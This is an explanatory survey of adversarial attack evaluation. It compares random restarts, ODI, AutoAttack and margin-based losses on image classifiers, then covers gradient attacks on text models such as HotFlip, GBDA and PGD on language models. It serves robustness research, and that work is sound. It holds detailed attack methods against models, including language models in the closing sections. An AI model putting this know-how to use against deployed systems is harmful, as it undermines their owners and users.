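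Longer runs were also enough to break an ALP network on ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues had claimed 27.9% accuracy for ALP against attacks that aim at a chosen wrong class. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy significantly, and running up to 1,000 steps lowered it to 0.6%. The loss surface around some images was bumpier than an ordinary network's, but PGD still succeeded when it ran for long enough. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the claimed figure came from other, unreleased networks.

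Attacks on some defences need a different gradient rather than more starts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed *ME-Net*, which deletes random pixels from each image, fills them in and classifies the result. Citing Mosbach and colleagues, they tested it with restarts as well as long runs. The next table compares an adversarially trained ME-Net with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using 100 attack steps per run.

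| Network | 1 run | 10 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ME-Net | 53.5% | 48.7% | 47.2% | 44.8% |
| Adversarial training alone | 45.1% | 43.4% | 42.7% | 41.7% |

Fifty runs broke 16% of ME-Net's surviving images, about twice the share for the other network, but ME-Net was still ahead, and Yang and colleagues concluded that it was more robust. Tramèr and colleagues objected that restarts are usually not enough if each gradient reflects only one random choice of deleted pixels, so they averaged the gradient over 40 such choices at every step. This attack cut accuracy from 50% to 32% on a version of ME-Net that fills in the pixels by a simpler method. Adversarial training alone keeps more than 40% on the same type of network. The restarts had pointed to a weakness in ME-Net but still made it look more robust than adversarial training.

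Averaging gradients also works against a defence that makes the loss surface jagged on purpose. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the loss jump. Its designers claimed 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training, based on attacks of 20 to 40 steps without repetitions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly displaced copies of the image at each of 100 steps, and robust accuracy fell to 0.16%. Their attack takes two million gradient computations per image, the same number as 10,000 runs of 200 steps, but uses them to find a better direction at each step instead of trying more starting points.

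Gradient masking still misleads evaluations of newer defences. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found a remarkable degree of masking in fully differentiable models with no component that would obviously block the gradients. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence, which combines a network's internal features at several noisy image resolutions, masks gradients through its randomness and the way it combines its predictions. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports that attacks adapted to this defence lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

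## The view that starts and losses should be chosen deliberately

Tashiro, Song and Ermon argue in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (2020) that the uniform noise used in ordinary restarts is a poor source of variety. Two noisy copies of a photograph differ in almost every pixel, but the network may give them nearly the same logits and gradients, in which case PGD moves both towards the same kind of error. Adversarial training makes this more likely because it makes the network less sensitive to small pixel changes. A flat restart curve may therefore mean only that the attacker has repeated much the same attack.

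### Starting points with different logits

Their method, Output Diversified Initialization (ODI), puts a short extra climb before each run of PGD. The attacker first picks a uniformly random point in the box, as usual, and then draws a random direction w, which has one number between −1 and 1 for each class. Two gradient steps move the image so that its logits f(x) shift along that direction:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + ε · sign( ∇ₓ wᵀf(xₖ) ) )

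If the random weights w are 0.9 for "truck" and −0.7 for "cat", the two initial steps tend to raise the truck logit and lower the cat logit. Ordinary PGD then starts from the resulting image. The next run draws new weights and starts somewhere else. Each initial step has size ε, so two of them can move a colour value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Using up to 16 initial steps instead of two made almost no difference.

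Tashiro and colleagues measured how much runs differed on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using ten runs for each of 100 images. The table gives the average distance between the logits of two runs on the same image and the cosine similarity of their gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

| | Distance between logits | Similarity of gradients |
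|---|---|---|
| Starting points, uniform noise | 0.376 | 0.900 |
| Starting points, ODI | 6.406 | 0.672 |
| End points, uniform noise | 0.572 | 0.939 |
| End points, ODI | 1.091 | 0.881 |

ODI's starting points are 17 times as far apart in their logits as those chosen with uniform noise. Most of that variety disappears during gradient ascent, but the end points are still almost twice as far apart.

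The random direction does not depend on which class is correct, so it can also make the network more confident in the right answer before PGD begins. A single run from an ODI start fooled the network on fewer images than a single run from uniform noise. ODI overtook uniform noise only as more runs were added, so it is useful only to an attacker who restarts.

### Six defences

Tashiro and colleagues then attacked six published CIFAR-10 defences with an ε of 8/255 and 20 steps of PGD per run. ODI adds two steps to each run, which increases the computation by a tenth.

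| Defence | 1 run | 20 runs, uniform noise | 20 runs, ODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAT (extra unlabelled images) | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% |
| RST (Carmon and colleagues) | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% |
| Feature scattering | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% |
| Metric learning | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% |
| Free adversarial training | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% |
| YOPO | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% |

Twenty ordinary runs lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points compared with one run. Replacing the uniform starts with ODI lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17.0 points. Carmon and colleagues had found that the restart curve for their network, RST, was nearly flat. It was flat here too, and ODI gained less on RST than on any other network, which suggests that the original evaluation was nearly right.

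The feature-scattering network, by contrast, had the largest gain from ordinary restarts and by far the largest from ODI. Tashiro and colleagues report that the two gains are correlated across the six defences, but a small gain from ordinary restarts is little help in predicting the gain from ODI. Ordinary restarts gained 0.7 points on UAT and 0.8 on free adversarial training, while ODI then gained 4.5 points on UAT and 2.2 on free adversarial training.

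ODI made little difference on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, where robust accuracy after 20 runs was 90.06% with ODI and 90.31% without it. Tashiro and colleagues suspect that MNIST networks are closer to linear, so varying the pixels already varies the logits. ODI helped more on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes. On DENOISE, the noise-filtering ImageNet network, attacks that aimed at a fixed wrong class succeeded on 36.5% of the images with ODI and 30.9% without it.

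ODI uses gradients to choose its starting points, so it can also weaken an attack where gradients are uninformative. Gradient attacks are known to struggle against the same MNIST network when changes to the image are measured by straight-line (l2) distance. In that setting, an attack that looks for the smallest change leading to a chosen wrong class needed an average distance of 3.395 with ODI and 2.964 with ordinary random starts.

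### Aiming each run at a different class

Restarts can also differ in their goal. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack picks a new wrong class at every restart and raises that class's logit relative to the correct one. In their one-dimensional example, half the random starts fail because the margin uses whichever of the two wrong classes has the higher logit. The logit of class 2 minus that of the correct class, class 0, rises in only one direction, so an attack targeting class 2 succeeds from every starting point.

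Many groups have attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, so their results can be used to compare ways of allocating gradient steps. The next table takes one result from Croce and Hein and the rest from Tashiro and colleagues, who also list those of Gowal and colleagues. The middle column gives the number of gradient steps used on an image that survives every run.

| Attack | Gradient steps | Robust accuracy |
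|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, 20 runs of 20 steps | 400 | 46.03% |
| Uniform noise, tuned, 180 runs of 1,000 steps | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| ODI, 20 runs of 22 steps | 440 | 44.32% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, 9 runs of 100 steps | 900 | 44.28% |
| MultiTargeted, 180 runs of 1,000 steps | 180,000 | 44.03% |
| ODI, tuned, 20 runs of 160 steps | 3,200 | 43.99% |

ODI with 440 steps broke more images than tuned PGD with 180,000. The last five rows are within about half a point of each other, so the choice of starts and targets mainly changed how much computation the attacker needed. On MNIST, the deliberate choices saved much less computation. Tuned PGD with 1,800 runs reduced accuracy to 88.21%, slightly lower than MultiTargeted's 88.36%, and ODI needed 1,000 runs of 1,050 steps to reach 88.13%.

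### How AutoAttack spends its budget

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, without repeated random restarts. They blamed many of PGD's failures on a badly chosen step size and on the cross-entropy loss, problems that a new starting point does not fix.

Auto-PGD adapts the step size during the run. It begins with steps of 2ε, the full width of the box, and checks its progress at fixed points, the first after 22% of the steps. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size did not change at the previous check. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. Large early steps explore the box, and small later ones refine the result. The user only has to choose the total number of steps.

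Croce and Hein also replaced the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to zero when the logits are large. Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, the maximum is over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong.

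Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks with five runs of 100 steps. Changing the loss lowered average robust accuracy by four to six points, while adapting the step size lowered it by one or two. Auto-PGD left an average of 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR. The fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best left 54.84% and 50.47% with the same losses. On one network with very large logits, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 79.67%, while a targeted version with DLR left 41.16%.

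In AutoAttack, the targeted version replaces random restarts. For each image, it makes one 100-step run towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. On CIFAR-10, those are all the wrong classes. AutoAttack also includes one cross-entropy run, nine targeted runs of FAB (an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary), and one run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

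Outside MNIST, nine targeted runs lowered robust accuracy further than five untargeted runs from random starts in 35 of 36 comparisons. The differences ranged from 0.4 to 12.5 points. The one exception was a network defended with k-Winners-Take-All, which makes the loss surface discontinuous, so following a gradient towards any class is of limited use. On MNIST, the untargeted runs did better on six of nine networks, worse on two and equally well on one. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attack, which had 900 steps while the untargeted attack had 500. Four more random starts could account for some of the smallest differences, but they are unlikely to account for gaps of several points on networks where extra restarts usually make little difference.

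AutoAttack's results were lower than the published robust accuracy for 48 of 49 defences without internal randomness, by more than ten points in 13 cases. The exception was a network whose designers had attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps. They had measured 52.81% robust accuracy, three images in 10,000 below AutoAttack's 52.84%. Many restarts can therefore match a well-designed set of attacks, but here they took 36,000 gradient steps per surviving image, compared with 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries for AutoAttack.

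It is also doubtful that those 180 restarts were ordinary. Croce and Hein describe the attack only as a variant of PGD. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) reports that the paper that introduced the network also described an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. If the 180 runs came from that attack, each of CIFAR-10's nine wrong classes was targeted twenty times, and the case is no evidence that random starts help on their own.

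### When the loss misleads from almost every start

New starts help if some of them lead to an error. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes networks on which following the loss gradient takes the attack in the wrong direction from nearly every starting point. The margin loss can rise because the logit of the strongest wrong class rises or because the logit of the correct class falls. If these require opposite changes to the image, the attack follows the one with the steeper gradient, even if the other would have led to an error.

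Suppose an attacker can move a single input value by up to 2 in either direction. At the original value, the correct class has a logit of 6 and its rival has 1, so the margin (the rival's logit minus the correct one) is −5. Moving right lowers the correct logit by 3 per unit and the rival's by 1, so the margin rises to −1 at the right-hand edge, where the classifier is still correct. Moving left first raises both logits at those same rates, and the margin falls to −7 after one unit. Over the next unit, the correct logit stays at 9 while the rival's rises to 10, and the classifier errs. PGD on the margin moves right from starting points in three quarters of the interval, and fails from all of them. An attack that only raises the rival's logit moves left from any starting point and succeeds.

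In this example, a few restarts would find the error. But with thousands of pixels, almost every starting point in the box may lead the wrong way. Ma and colleagues tested this on four CIFAR-10 defences with 100 restarts of 400 steps, or 40,000 gradient steps per surviving image. They compared the result with ODI and their own attack, Margin Decomposition. Margin Decomposition follows only one part of the margin for the first 20 steps, switching between the rival's logit and the correct one from run to run, then the full margin for 80 steps.

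| Defence | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 runs of 400 steps | ODI | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 72.48% | 70.70% | 50.85% | 45.07% |
| Feature scattering | 68.64% | 64.10% | 44.89% | 42.16% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 59.86% | 56.00% | 46.32% | 39.91% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 60.95% | 64.08% | 44.73% | 39.39% |

Even after 100 restarts, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by at least 16 to 26 points. The restarts covered only 1,000 images, but sampling error could explain no more than about three points of the gap. The apparent rise for bilateral training must come from differences in the images or settings, since adding runs to the same attack can't raise robust accuracy. PGD may also have been weaker than necessary. Tashiro and colleagues reduced the feature-scattering network's accuracy to 56.49% with 20 ordinary runs of only 20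 steps each, though that is still 14 points above Margin Decomposition's result.

These errors change which defence looks best. Among 17 defences, adversarial interpolation ranked first under PGD, with 73.05% after five restarts, but tenth under Margin Decomposition. Restarts left the order of models unchanged in several other studies, but a loss that is misleading on only some models can easily reverse it.

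Choosing target classes does not always solve the problem either. MultiTargeted, which uses the plain margin between the target's logit and the correct one, still left the adversarial-interpolation network with 66.30% accuracy, while the targeted attack with DLR left it with 37.53%. On most of the other defences, including ordinary adversarial training, the two attacks were within half a percentage point of each other. The choice of loss therefore mattered most on the networks where PGD had failed badly.

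These networks passed the usual checks for gradient masking. PGD succeeded on every image when Ma and colleagues removed the limit on how much the image could change. It also did better than a single-step attack and SPSA. They then drew 100,000 random points in the box around each of 1,000 images that had survived PGD, and found no adversarial example.

SPSA climbs the same loss using gradient estimates from the model's outputs, so a misleading loss could explain why it failed even if its estimates were accurate. When Ma and colleagues gave SPSA the losses from Margin Decomposition, its success rate rose by 11 to 17 points on three of the networks. This supports their diagnosis that the problem was the loss, not the computation of its gradient.

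They traced much of the problem to label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class less than full probability and to share the rest evenly among the others. This discourages any wrong class's logit from responding strongly to the image. Adding label smoothing to adversarial training raised robust accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under Margin Decomposition it fell from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the apparent gain of six points was an artefact of the PGD attack.

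### Learned directions and random steps

ODI draws its directions without regard to the model. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, ran ODI 50 times against 11 defences and recorded which directions had led to errors. On some networks, the successful directions tended to lower the correct class's logit at the start, as one would expect, but on others they tended to raise it. The increase fits imbalanced gradients, where the path to an error can pass through points at which the network is more confident in the right answer.

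Adaptive Auto Attack draws random directions for the first run only. It then adds up the directions that succeeded and biases later draws towards the same signs, while leaving most classes random. With five runs of 30 steps, this lowered robust accuracy by 0.10 to 2.51 points more than ODI on the 11 defences. Reversing the learned directions made the attack weaker than ODI on all 11, by up to 14.8 points, which is good evidence that the direction matters and not just the variety.

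Before each new run, the attack also drops a growing share of the images, choosing those with the lowest loss because they look unlikely to be broken, and it gives the rest longer runs. This makes sense if images differ greatly in their chance of being broken, but an image that only rare starts can break may be among those dropped. The attack measured lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all of the nearly 50 defences tested, by about 0.1 points on average. It usually needed about a tenth of AutoAttack's forward passes and a fifth of its gradient computations. The reduction was smaller on defences such as feature scattering, where it needed more than a third of the forward passes.

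At every step, WITCHcraft draws a separate random step size for each colour value, uniformly between zero and twice the usual size. Two runs from the same start can then end in different places, and a run is less likely to get caught in a loop. Chiang and colleagues proposed this as a substitute for restarts that needs less computation. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, one WITCHcraft run of 100 steps left 45.20% robust accuracy, while ten ordinary runs of 20 steps left 45.21% and took twice as much computation.

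However, one ordinary run of 100 steps left accuracy at 45.29%, so most of the reduction in computation came from using a single long run. Random step sizes helped more in short runs, where they lowered accuracy from 47.04% to 45.92% with 20 steps, and on MNIST, where they lowered it by 0.8 points with 100 steps and 0.9 with 500. On the CIFAR-10 network, ODI and the targeted attacks lowered accuracy almost a point further than WITCHcraft did.

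### Random starts in recent evaluations

Better losses have continued to reduce the need for large sets of attacks. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, keep the two-stage design of Margin Decomposition but compute the margin from probabilities instead of logits. Their loss is the probability of the most probable wrong class minus that of the correct class. They tested 29 networks from the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. On every network, one run of 100 steps came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack in about 3% of the running time. Adding a targeted Auto-PGD attack gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29, in a quarter of the time.

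Xie and colleagues also divided the same 100 steps among several runs. On all six networks they tested, two runs of 50 steps succeeded on slightly fewer images than one run of 100, by at most 0.08 points, and five runs of 20 steps succeeded on fewer still, by 0.23 to 0.46 points. With a good loss and a small fixed number of steps, one long run therefore works better than several shorter ones. The experiment doesn't measure what extra runs of 100 steps would add.

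The most direct test of the random start itself is in *Less is More?*, a study of AutoAttack's components that Melis, Scionis and colleagues presented in July 2025. They switched each component on and off while attacking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on four networks. Three were adversarially trained and had different architectures, and the fourth used k-Winners-Take-All.

Turning on the random start changed the success rate of the full AutoAttack by at most 0.1 points, or one image, on the three adversarially trained networks, and the direction of the change varied. When the cross-entropy attack was run alone, a random start never helped and reduced its successes by up to three images, with the largest drop on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Melis and colleagues conclude that the benefit of random initialisation may depend on the architecture, but differences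 of one to three images, measured with a single random seed, are weak evidence for this.

The random start had a larger but inconsistent effect on the k-Winners-Take-All network. It raised the success rate of the cross-entropy attack from 64.3% to 65.6%, and the combined rate of the cross-entropy and targeted attacks from 75.6% to 76.7%. When the attacks also averaged their gradients, the random start lowered the combined rate from 76.5% to 76.0%. Adding Square Attack, without averaging or random starts, raised the combined rate much more, from 75.6% to 86.5%.

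By contrast, the targeted attack clearly helped on the three adversarially trained networks. It raised the success rate under l-infinity limits, without random starts or averaging, from 28.6% to 32.2% on one, from 38.8% to 41.4% on another and from 40.3% to 41.8% on the transformer. FAB and Square Attack then added at most one image, although they more than quadrupled the number of model evaluations. Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two Auto-PGD attacks unless there are signs of gradient masking.

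Their result on random starts is weak evidence about restarts. Turning on the random start changes where the attack begins, but each run still gets only one attempt. If random points are on average no better as starting points than the original image, the success rate should hardly change, even if a second or third attempt would have succeeded on some images. To measure the benefit of restarts, an evaluator would have to try several random starts for each target class and count the images where the first fails but a later one succeeds.

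## How gradient attacks on text get back to words

PGD on images can start and stop anywhere in the box, because every point in it is a picture. A language model, however, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. The gradient shows how changing these numbers would raise the loss, but the changed numbers usually don't match any token's embedding. An attack on text therefore needs an extra step, called discretisation, to turn its continuous result back into tokens.

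Runs from different random starts can end at different points but produce the same text. A run can also fool the model before discretisation but fail afterwards. How often either happens depends on how the attack converts its result back to words.

### Why the image recipe fails

Another way to represent a token is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, point out that one-hot vectors allow no infinitesimal change, since no one-hot vector lies between those for "film" and "movie". They therefore trained text classifiers against small changes to the embeddings. They proposed this as a way to make classifiers more accurate, not as a defence, because the changed embeddings matched no word and an attacker presumably could not reach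 the embedding layer.

The box of radius ε has no simple counterpart in text either. Raina and Gales (2022) note in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* that a small change in embedding space need not be a small change in the words. The simplest alternative is to limit how many words the attack may change, but changing even one word can be too much. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) give the example of "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

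Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, require more of an adversarial text than of an adversarial image. Both should fool the classifier and resemble the original, but the text should also read fluently and keep its original label. Small pixel changes rarely make a person see a panda as another animal, so image attacks usually preserve the label without having to enforce it. But an attack on a sentiment classifier could replace "amazing" with "awful", and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

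### Taking the nearest word

The most direct method changes the embeddings as if they were pixels and then replaces each one with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. *TextBugger* (2018) describes this recipe for two image attacks. One adds noise in proportion to the sign of the gradient, and the other, DeepFool, looks for the shortest way across the decision boundary. The new word at position i is the w that minimises

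‖ e(w) − (eᵢ + δᵢ) ‖

where e(w) is the embedding of w, eᵢ is the original embedding and δᵢ is the change. A random start would add random noise to each embedding before the first gradient step.

A toy example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a vocabulary has only three words, with two-dimensional embeddings A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1). The original word is A, and four runs from different random starts end at the points in the table.

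| End point | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Resulting word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.1) | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.14 | B |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.06 | B |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.92 | 0.22 | 1.20 | B |
| (0.45, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.75 | A |

Three runs map to the same word, B, so the attacker has only one new text to try. The fourth maps back to the original word, A, however high its loss was at (0.45, 0.4). Even if the classifier made an error at that point, the run fails because the classifier labels A correctly. The first three runs may fail too, since the loss at B can be much lower than at the points where they ended.

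When every start leads to B, the chance p that a single run succeeds is 1 if B fools the classifier and 0 if it does not, so restarts don't help.

The size of the allowed change also matters. If the attack may move each coordinate of A by less than 0.5, every end point is still nearest to A, so restarts cannot change the text. If the limit is 1, a starting point chosen uniformly at random is nearest to B 22% of the time and to C equally often, so the random start alone often changes the word.

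Real embeddings have many more dimensions, which makes such lucky changes rarer. An embedding always returns to its original word if it has moved less than half the distance to the nearest other word. A longer move changes the word only if it goes far enough towards another one. As Miyato and colleagues note, random noise in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to the gradient, and it is also nearly at right angles to the direction of any particular word. With 300 dimensions, noise as long as the distance to a neighbouring word typically covers only about 6% of that distance in the neighbour's direction, when it would have to cover 50% to change the word.

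The nearest-word method moves every embedding at once, so a limit on changes large enough to replace one word may replace many. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) objects that the method treats all tokens as equally vulnerable and produces nonsensical "word salad".

Xu and colleagues tested this by tuning six attacks until each lowered a classifier's accuracy to about the same level, for example 90%, 80% or 70% on restaurant reviews. They then compared the quality of the texts. Two attacks that combined plain gradient steps with the nearest-word rule did very poorly and mostly produced incoherent text. An automatic grammar scorer, which they had first tried as a measure of fluency, gave such texts very high acceptability scores, so a high score from a language model does not guarantee that a text is readable.

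Even a single nearest word can be a poor choice. In embeddings that Miyato and colleagues had trained without adversarial training, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", because both words can describe the same nouns.

An attack can do better if it moves embeddings only towards real words. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) describes a method that builds each change from the directions between a word and its nearest neighbours. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) used this method to produce texts by replacing only the word with the largest change. In one case, replacing "this" with "that" changed the prediction from negative to positive. Methods without the restriction hardly ever produced such texts. A random start here could be a random mixture of directions towards neighbouring words, which should reach new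 words more often than noise in all directions.

### Decoding with a language model

*Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the nearest-word rule with a decoder that takes context into account. Its attack, T-PGD, uses BERT, a masked language model trained to fill in hidden words. T-PGD changes the embeddings and passes them through several of BERT's layers. The output layer then scores every token in the vocabulary for each position in the text, and T-PGD uses these scores to choose the tokens.

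The attack begins by hiding one randomly chosen word. Each run then adds uniform random noise to the embeddings. At every step, T-PGD decodes the current embeddings into a text and, if the text passes a filter, tests it on the target model. If the attack has not succeeded, it updates the change δ to the embeddings by

δₜ = Proj( δₜ₋₁ + α · g / ‖g‖ )

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the change and α is the step size. The gradients come from the attacker's own copy of BERT, and the target model only has to reveal its decisions. T-PGD is therefore not strictly a white-box attack, but its search works in the same way.

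After a failed attempt, T-PGD continues from the changed embeddings, not from the embeddings of the decoded words. In the toy example, steps of 0.2 from A towards B pass through (0.2, 0) and (0.4, 0), both nearest to A, and enter B's region at (0.6, 0). An attack that went back to the nearest word after every step would return to A each time and never reach B.

T-PGD has an outer loop that draws new noise and starts again, so it has restarts in almost the same sense as PGD on images. But its runs are not independent. They all share the same hidden word, because the algorithm chooses it before the outer loop begins. T-PGD also tests a text only if it is more similar to the original than every text tested so far, including those from earlier runs, so a later run may produce a text that would fool the model but never test it. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ therefore does not hold, and later runs are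 likely to add less than it predicts.

Yuan and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier of film-review sentences and succeeded on 97.0% of them with masking, which hides a word, but on only 92.2% without it. This suggests that some variety in the words helps. The comparison does not measure the value of restarts, because masking also changes the decoder's input.

In another test, Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient-based changes with random noise of the same mean and variance. The success rate on the same classifier fell from 97.0% to 47.5%. Random noise decoded into words can therefore change the prediction quite often, although the hidden word may account for some of these successes. The noise also produced texts less like the originals, with an average sentence similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.92 for the gradient-based changes, where identical sentences score 1.

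The decoder does not always preserve the meaning. T-PGD's loss includes a term that rewards changes that still let the decoder recover the original text. Without this term, the success rate rose to 100%, but similarity fell to 0.79. Even with the term, human judges labelled only 68% of the T-PGD texts correctly, compared with 92% of the originals. Guessing would have given about 50%, so an attack success rate near 100% overstates how often the attack changed the prediction without changing the meaning.

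### Ranking single swaps

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, avoid discretisation by never leaving the set of real texts. HotFlip uses the gradient only to rank possible swaps. If position i contains token a, the estimated rise in the loss L from replacing it with token b is

∂L/∂xᵢᵇ − ∂L/∂xᵢᵃ

where xᵢᵇ is the entry for token b in the one-hot vector at position i. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap at every position.

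In the toy example, suppose the gradient with respect to the embedding at A is (0.6, 0.9). The estimated gain is 0.6 for moving to B and 0.9 for moving to C, so HotFlip chooses C. The estimate assumes that the loss keeps rising at the same rate until the new word. Swapping a word is a long step, so the actual loss at C could be lower than at A. HotFlip therefore computes a new gradient after each swap.

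HotFlip combines several swaps with a beam search, which keeps the most promising partial solutions at each stage and extends all of them. With a beam of 10, five swaps take about 50 forward passes and 50 backward passes. Testing every swap directly in the same search would take about 50,000 forward passes for a 20-word sentence with 50 candidates per word.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a news classifier that reads individual characters. When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence. Beam search, which keeps several candidates at each step, was more effective than keeping only the best one. The beam thus provides some of the variety that an image attacker gets from restarts.

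HotFlip starts from the original text rather than a continuous point, and it follows fixed rules, so a second run gives the same result. An attacker could instead begin each run with a few random swaps. But unless the search can undo them, these swaps use up some of the allowed changes and may damage the meaning before the attack begins.

The limits on replacements can matter more than the search. In a word-level test, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original, and they left common words such as "the" alone. With one or two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. Xu and colleagues mainly limited the number of swaps HotFlip could make. On other classifiers of film reviews, a single swap lowered accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1%. The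 two experiments are not directly comparable, but they show that strict limits on changes in meaning can leave few adversarial examples to find.

### Optimising probabilities over tokens

An attack can give every token in the vocabulary a probability and adjust these probabilities, instead of moving an embedding away from a word. This replaces a discrete choice with continuous variables, which researchers call a relaxation. Guo and colleagues used a relaxation in their gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA).

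GBDA stores a table Θ with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token. Higher entries make a token more likely. To get a gradient, the attack draws random weights for the tokens at position i by

π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ) / T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ) / T)

Here gᵢⱼ is random noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and T is a temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on one token, while a high temperature spreads it over many. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, which varies smoothly with Θ, so the attack can use gradients to update Θ.

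In the toy example, weights of 0.5 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.2 on C give an average of (0.3, 0.2), which is not the embedding of any word. This mixture may fool the model even if none of the three words does.

The loss has three parts. The first falls to zero once the model is wrong by a large enough margin. The second measures how unlikely the text is under a language model, and the third measures how far its meaning has moved from the original. The attack takes 100 steps, averaging over ten draws of the noise at each step. It then returns to words by sampling a token at each position, and stops when the model misclassifies a sampled text or after 100 samples.

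GBDA's starting table is based on the original text rather than chosen at random. Every entry is zero except those for the original tokens, which Guo and colleagues set to 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, each original token starts with a probability of about 84% or 99%. For a text of 20 tokens, the chance of drawing the original unchanged is about 3% with the lower setting and 83% with the higher one, so the higher setting keeps the search much closer to the original text at the start.

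Repeating the attack can still give a different result, because it draws new noise at every step. A random start in the usual sense would also add noise to the starting table. Drawing more texts from a finished table takes little computation, but they all come from one set of probabilities, whereas a restart may lead to a different set. If the table's probabilities have settled almost entirely on one text, a hundred draws will mostly repeat that text.

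Sampling worked well on the classifiers that Guo and colleagues attacked. On 1,000 news items, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.5%. But they warn that some sampled texts fail even when the optimisation has succeeded, because the loss is computed on mixtures of tokens and not on actual tokens. The run that returned to A failed in the same way.

Writing the tokens out as text can cause a further loss. GBDA may choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the model's tokeniser may split that word into "juic" and "y". The model then receives different tokens from those the attack tested. Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made a successful attack fail. They computed their accuracies after re-tokenising the text.

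Some of their successes are also doubtful because the attack changed the meaning of the text. In one example, the classifier had to judge whether a sentence about limits on pesticides supported or contradicted the statement "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water." GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and the prediction changed from contradiction to support. The replacement reverses the statement, so the new prediction may well be correct.

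### Projecting onto the probability simplex

GBDA doesn't need a projection step, because its formula always gives weights that sum to 1. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) update the weights directly and project them onto the probability simplex after each step, much as PGD on images clips pixels. The simplex is the set of all possible weights for a position that are at least 0 and sum to 1. For three words, it is a triangle with a word at each corner.

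Suppose a gradient step changes the weights of A, B and C to 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1. These add up to 1.2, and one is negative. The projection subtracts the same amount from each weight and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the total is 1. Here it subtracts 0.15, which leaves 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so C is removed entirely. On a large vocabulary, the projection tends to remove many tokens this way.

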